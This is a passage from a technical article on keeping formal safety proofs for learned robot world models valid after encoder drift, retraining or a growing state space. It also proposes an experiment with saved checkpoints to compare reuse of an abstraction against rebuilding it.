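If the encoder changes too, a safety proof can fail even though every transition still holds. Suppose a robot moves along a 10-metre corridor, and the zone beyond 7.5 metres is forbidden. The encoder turns position p into x = p/10, so cell 4, from 0.75 to 1, represents exactly the forbidden zone. After retraining, the encoder gives x = p/12, so 7.5 metres becomes 0.625, which lies in cell 3. A proof that no path enters cell 4 then no longer guarantees that the robot stays out of the forbidden zone.

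Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, found evidence that encoder drift matters. They trained world models on sequences of robot-arm tasks and measured forgetting, the drop in performance on earlier tasks, on a scale where a scripted expert scores 100. One model, PWM, adds new dynamics modules for each task and freezes the old ones. With an encoder that kept changing, PWM did about as well as TD-MPC2, which has a single dynamics network. When both models used a frozen encoder, average forgetting was 3.85 points for PWM and 34.97 for TD-MPC2. Freezing the old dynamics modules therefore helped only when the encoder was frozen too. But the frozen encoder had an unusual advantage, because Zhou and colleagues had trained it on demonstrations of every task, including the later ones.

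Freezing the encoder avoids this drift and may reduce performance only slightly, if at all, when only the dynamics change. In *JEPA-TTT*'s tests, AdaJEPA had an average score of 0.299 with a frozen encoder and 0.297 when it updated the encoder's last layer. In PushObj, both versions improved the success rate by 28.3 points. Changes in appearance, such as different lighting, may still require a new encoder.

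AdaJEPA's default version updates part of the encoder, but with a learning rate one-fiftieth of the predictor's. For the shape seen in training, Niu and colleagues measured its errors in both the new and the original latent space. The squared offset was 0.49 of its original value in the new space and 0.53 in the original one, so the latent space seems to have drifted little within an episode.

Even if the encoder is frozen, an old cell can come to also represent a new physical situation. Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to turn latent states back into images, and it sometimes rendered an unseen object as a similar shape from the training data. If both shapes fall into the same cell, a label that is correct for one may be wrong for the other. *Before We Adapt* (2026) also finds that latent states can be sensitive to changes in physical context, and concludes that learning a latent space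 does not by itself make it stable.

If the encoder has to change, the developer can relabel the cells. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) does something similar with a library of learned behaviors, updating the encoder after each task and then recomputing where every stored behavior lies in the new latent space. For an abstraction, the developer could store observations of known unsafe states and pass them through the new encoder. If any of them land in a cell marked safe, that cell's label is wrong.

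Samples cannot prove that the other labels are right. To prove that, the verifier would have to bound the encoder's output over all unsafe states. This may be possible when the encoder's input is a short list of numbers. It is much harder with camera images, because there is usually no exact description of every image that an unsafe state could produce.

### When the state space grows

New data can include states outside the old grid. In one of Wang and colleagues' maze tests, the moving object has a fifth of its original mass, so the same force makes it move faster, and it could exceed the highest speed in a grid built for the original object.

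If the weights stay the same and the developer treated everything outside the grid as forbidden, an old safety proof stays valid when the grid grows. No permitted action in the old safe set leads outside the old grid, so the new cells don't affect the proof. The developer has to compute transitions only for the new cells and for any old cells that led outside the old grid.

Extending the original running example to 1.25 adds cell 5, whose successor box is [0.6, 0.725]. Cell 5 leads only to cell 3, and no old cell needs a new transition. Every path still reaches cell 1 or 2 within two steps.

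Training on the new data usually changes the weights, so the developer must also test the old cells. The grid can grow quickly. If each coordinate has ten intervals, adding one to each increases the grid from 1,000 cells to 1,331 in three dimensions, and from 1 million to about 1.77 million in six.

Adding a coordinate causes more trouble. If the weight of a robot's load becomes an input to the model, the old successor boxes may cover only the load used before, and the developer then has to compute boxes for the full range of loads. The certified regions of Anisimov and colleagues have a similar limit, because they assume that the states, actions and unsafe labels stay the same.

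### An experiment with saved checkpoints

An experiment to measure how much of an abstraction survives fine-tuning, and to compare the strategies, could work as follows:

1. Train a ReLU dynamics model with three to six state coordinates. Build its abstraction, prove several properties, and save the boxes, search trees and safe sets.
2. Fine-tune copies of the model on more data from the same system, on data from a system with changed physics, and on states outside the old grid. For each kind of data, compare training all layers, only the last layer and a low-rank adapter.
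3. Save a checkpoint after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates.
4. Build a new abstraction from scratch at each checkpoint, with the same verifier and settings.
5. Run each reuse method on the same checkpoints and hardware, including a GPU.

The developer would record four main results:

| Result | Use |
|---|---|
| Old transitions kept | Shows how many would be outdated if the developer kept the old graph |
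| Transitions added, and the cells they start from | Shows whether the old graph is still sound and how many cells need repair |
| Proofs that survive, before and after repair | Shows how much the changes matter for safety |
| Total time, including tests and failed attempts at reuse | Shows whether reuse beats rebuilding |

The share of transitions kept could mislead on its own, because even if 99.9% are kept, the old graph may still lack a new one. If most updates add no transitions, slack tests or certified regions may be enough. Additions would favour local repair if they affect only a few cells, and rebuilding if they affect most. The experiment should also record how far the weights and outputs moved, so that developers can compare their own updates with the tested ones.

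Wei and Liu verified limits on a network's outputs over 100 consecutive updates but did not build a transition graph. *RIFAR* (2026) measures how much a robot model's behavior drifts between stages of continual training. Replaying the trajectories with the most drift reduced average and maximum drift overall.

Niu and colleagues came closest to measuring changed transitions. They compared several versions of a model on the same 1,879 states for one block shape and 2,364 for another, with the same nine actions in each state. The latent space is too large for a grid, but they also describe each physical state with five coordinates, two for the agent's position, two for the block's position, and one for the block's angle. A researcher could train a decoder to recover these coordinates from the predictions, divide the coordinate space into grid cells, and count how often two versions of the model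 send the same state to different cells. This would give a first estimate of how many transitions change, but it could not prove that the old graph is still sound.
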